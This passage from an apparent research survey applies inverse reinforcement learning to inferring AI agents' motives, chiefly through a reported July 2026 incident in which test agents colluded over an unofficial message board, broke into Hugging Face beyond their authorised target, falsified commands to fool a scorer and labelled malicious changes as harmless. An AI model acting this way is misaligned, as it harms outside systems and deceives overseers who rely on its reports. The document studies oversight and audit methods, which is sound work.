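All these observers know which system they are watching and what it did. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) gives its observer only a stream of observations of the environment, from which it must work out whether the changes come from an agent and, if so, what policy that agent follows. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan propose that an agent can recognise another by treating it as a variation on itself.

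The observer started as a copy of a small network trained to collect three pieces of food in a game on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent it observed had learned a different game, in which the goal was to reach the lower-left edge. The observer predicts how the grid would change after each possible action and weights each prediction by its estimate of how much the agent values that action. It then adjusts its networks so that the weighted prediction matches what happens next. As in MERIT-IRL, the observer is penalized for moving away from its prior, which here is the food-collecting network. Another penalty pushes it to commit to particular actions.

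Kuhn and colleagues added a decoy that moved at random, then had the observer play the edge game using the action-values it had learned. Averaged over five runs, the observer did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and approached the original agent's performance, so it had learned to ignore the decoy. But a random walk is easy to distinguish from purposeful movement. An object that drifted towards the lower-left edge would look much like the agent, and the experiment doesn't test whether the observer could tell them apart.

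The observer recovers the agent's policy but not its objective. If someone built a wall across the grid with a gap far to the right, an observer who knew only the policy of moving down and left would expect the agent to get stuck, but one who knew that the agent was rewarded for reaching the edge could predict that it would go around the wall.

The observer's action-values don't close this gap, because its predictions depend only on the differences between them, which potential shaping leaves unchanged. The penalty for indecision also exaggerates these differences, so their size no longer shows how strongly the agent prefers one action to another.

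### From separate responses to one long log

| Study | Observed system | Behaviour used | Reference system | Could episodes be repeated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beigi and colleagues | Language model, 7 billion parameters | 50,000 pairs of responses | Same model before RLHF | Yes, with any prompt |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Language models, 70 and 410 million parameters | 1,500 sentences, plus 500 for testing | Same model before RLHF | Yes |
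| Bou and colleagues | Language models, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Pairs of completions of about 20 tokens, in five batches | Same model before RLHF | Yes |
| Okcu and colleagues | Language-model agent, about 20 billion parameters | 3,194 decisions in 200 runs | None | Yes, in the same grid |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Small game-playing network | Observations from repeated episodes | Agent trained on another game | Yes |

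No published study from 2026 appears to infer a reward from one long run of a language-model agent. Okcu and colleagues' 200 runs average only 16 decisions each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes an experiment with arithmetic questions that take one to five tool calls. *rePIRL* (2026) applies IRL to longer chains of reasoning, but uses the inferred rewards to train models rather than audit them.

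IR³ might still be adaptable to a single log, because it needs only one response from the new model for each prompt. An overseer could treat the agent's full input at each step as the prompt and its recorded action as the response. The old model could then generate four alternative actions for that step, without anyone resetting the deployed agent. The overseer would need a copy of the old model, which developers often keep private, and a lot of varied data. The best rank correlation fell from 0.89 with 50,000 pairs to 0.79 with 5,000. A log would also provide less varied data, because its successive steps resemble one another more than separate prompts do.

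The result would also mean something different for an agent whose training rewards the outcome of a whole task. The ratio between its new and old action probabilities would reflect how much an action raises the reward the agent can expect from the task, not the reward for the action itself. For example, a coding agent might earn a reward only when its program passes the tests. Opening the right file early makes success more likely, so the reconstruction would give that action a high score, and the overseer might mistake a step in the agent's plan for one of its goals.

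## Inferring motive from a real record: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators had to work out why from the records the agents left. The attack began during an internal test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what its models could do.

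The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data, called the flag. Its instructions said that any other method would fail. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

### How investigators reached a motive

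The main independent account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had other AI agents read them and spot-checked the results.

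An analysis agent tagged every motive it found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The "scorer" in the table is the program that decided whether an agent had passed.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
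| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent also picked a main motive for each transcript. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer, not stealing answers. Other evidence supports this. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, which an agent that only wanted the answer would have little reason to do. Many were also confident their own task was impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal. The agents' interest in Hugging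 Face also fell when the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weaker evidence because many agents had stopped running by then.

In its technical report, OpenAI instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. In both accounts the agents wanted to pass the test, but they hoped to do it in different ways. An IRL observer might infer the same reward function under either account, yet the two call for different precautions. Keeping answers off the internet would stop an agent looking for answers, but not one trying to fool the scorer.

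METR was cautious about the split between the two motives because it found them often ambiguous and had no time to check the labels in detail. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it. The conclusion that the scorer mattered is firmer than the 60–30 split because it also rests on what the attacking agents did with the flag.

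OpenAI also reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests that agents cheated because they couldn't pass otherwise, not because they valued breaking in for its own sake. But an agent with a solvable task may have finished before it found the message board, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to take part.

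The behaviour may have originated in training. OpenAI's review of earlier training runs found that some agents had earned reward by exploiting their environments, and that such probing became more common as training went on. This helps explain a general tendency, but it can't show which motive led a particular agent to join.

### What an IRL estimator would have needed

No published analysis appears to have fitted a reward function to this record, and METR's description of its methods includes no IRL estimator. Anyone who tried would first have to decide what counts as an action. If each command is an action, many actions fit several motives. For example, the system could download a private dataset to look for answers or for clues about the scorer. If an action is a whole project, such as "investigate the scorer", labelling it already requires a judgement about motive.

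The state is just as hard to define. It must include the messages an agent had read, which were only some of those on the board. Some agents' working environments reset during the test, which returned their memory to an earlier point but left their messages in place. At least one agent later found messages it had sent but didn't remember.

The recorded actions were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified commands or outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. An estimator would treat each falsified command as a real choice.

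The observer would then need a model of the environment as the agents believed it to be, because the true model would give the wrong answer. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag. Suppose that a pass is worth 1, that searching further gives a 10% chance of passing, and that β = 10. An observer who uses the real scorer values submission at 1 and searching at 0.1, and expects an agent to keep searching about once in 8,000 choices. To make searching even as likely as submitting, the observer would have to add a reward of 0.9 for the search itself, and might conclude that the agents enjoyed breaking into systems. If the observer knows that the agents believed submission had only a 2% chance of passing, the predicted probability of searching is 69% without any added reward.

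Methods such as MERIT-IRL must also simulate what the system might do next. Here that would require simulating Hugging Face's systems and hundreds of other agents. The language-model audits that compare a model with its earlier version don't need a simulator, but they do need a copy of that version.

METR's seven motives could serve as candidate reward features, but the transcripts could hardly separate the two most common. At least 86 of the 100 agents expressed both, leaving at most 14 that expressed only one. The record therefore has too little variation along the distinction that matters most, which control engineers call a lack of excitation.

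About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, so an observer could treat their transcripts as many demonstrations of one policy, which a single deployed agent can't provide. But the demonstrations weren't independent. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to one coordinator. An observer learns much less from a hundred agents that join because others have joined than from a hundred that decide separately. An agent that follows requests may also act exactly like one that shares the group's goal. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to unofficial channels.

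Some agents gave up their own tasks to run risky experiments for the others. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing, and values the benefit to others at v, on a scale where its own pass is worth 1. It should volunteer if v is greater than p. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so p was close to 0 and even a tiny v would have been enough. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such a sacrifice therefore puts almost no lower limit on how much the agent cared about the others.

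### Written reasoning as evidence

The agents' written reasoning revealed their false belief about the scorer, which would have been only one of many guesses from their actions alone. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found agents that often wrote that they were doing something unintended. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. These findings corrected a late-July report by Fortune (2026) that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. An overseer would respond differently to an agent that doesn't know a rule than to one that ignores it, but both can produce the same log of actions.

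The agents' reasoning is still incomplete evidence of their motives. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting, so anyone who has to name such an agent's main motive must fill in part of it themselves. The reasoning was also so terse that METR marks passages it isn't sure it understood.

Sometimes an agent's actions suggested more about its motive than its reasoning did. METR found only rare, weak reasoning about hiding from people, but some agents attached harmless-looking descriptions to malicious changes. An analysis agent that reviewed one of these cases did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive.

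The agents' reasoning may have been informative here because they didn't expect it to count against them. They put great effort into falsifying their recorded commands but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. METR suggests this assumption may come from OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on its models' reasoning. More generally, a system that knows it is being observed may act to mislead whoever is estimating its objective.

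An overseer could take candidate beliefs and motives from the agents' reasoning and test them against later actions. The agents' stated fear of the scorer passes this test, because it predicts that they would hold back a flag they already had. A stated motive that predicts nothing about an agent's later choices deserves little weight.

### Replaying an ambiguous episode

A finished record can't show what an agent would have done if one fact had been different, but replaying the episode with that fact changed might. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, poses the open question of whether researchers could run many variations of an episode to tell if a model's bad action was a sign of serious misalignment or a misunderstanding. The institute knows of no prior work on this and suggests trying it on models deliberately made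 misaligned.

For the Hugging Face attack, an overseer could restart an agent just before it joined and tell it that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that wants to pass should then submit the flag, while one that values the break-in itself should carry on with it. Suppose an agent that wants to pass would carry on 20% of the time, and one that values the break-in would do so 80% of the time. If the agent carries on in two of ten replays, the results favour the wish to pass as the explanation by about 4,000 to 1. Another variation could offer either the answers or the scorer's code, but not both, which would help to decide between OpenAI's account and METR's.

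These replays need the original model, its full context and a safe copy of the environment it ran in. METR couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. An overseer could replay the other agents' recorded messages, but those messages would stay the same even if the restarted agent acted differently.

A variation can also change too much. UK AISI asks how to tell when a test has become so adversarial that it has jailbroken the model, pushing it into behaviour that is poor evidence of its own tendencies. Small changes to one belief or one incentive are less likely to do this and are easier to interpret. After the incident, OpenAI ran a model with the instructions and supporting software of a released product, and in preliminary experiments it attacked outside systems less than 1% as often as before. The behaviour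 evidently depended on the setting, but too much changed at once to tell which motive was responsible.

### Choosing tasks that narrow the possible rewards

An overseer can also design new tasks to distinguish between the reward functions that still fit the observed behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that learns from a person across a series of tasks. The person has an unknown reward function that stays the same throughout, and each task adds a known reward. The person demonstrates optimal behaviour for the sum of the two.

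Their main result for an observer who can design the tasks freely, including how actions lead from one state to another, is that the number of demonstrations needed to learn every state's reward to within ε grows only as log(1/ε). The observer repeatedly halves the range in which each reward could lie. Suppose a state's reward minus that of a fixed reference state is between −1 and 1. The observer builds a task in which the person can stay in that state or move to the reference state, and sets the known rewards so that the choice shows whether this difference is above or below 0. Each further task halves the range again, and after ten tasks it is about 0.002 wide. Each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state, so the observer can narrow all the rewards at once.

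If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may see the same uninformative choice again and again. For this case, Amin and colleagues bound the number of tasks in which the machine does noticeably worse than the person would want. For d reward features, the bound grows as d² log(d/ε). Parts of the reward function may remain unknown, but after a limited number of such mistakes they no longer matter for the tasks the machine meets.

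Applying this to an AI agent is an extrapolation, because the theorems concern an optimal demonstrator who reveals a complete policy. But the same idea could measure how much the volunteers cared about other agents. An overseer could test whether an agent would give up a 50% chance of passing its own task to help others. If it helped, the next test could raise the amount to 75%, and if it refused, the next could lower it to 25%.

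A noisy agent would make this search slower. When two options differ by 0.05 and β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational agent picks the better one 62% of the time. The overseer would need about 40 repetitions for the majority choice to be right 95% of the time. An early wrong answer would put every later test in the wrong half of the range.
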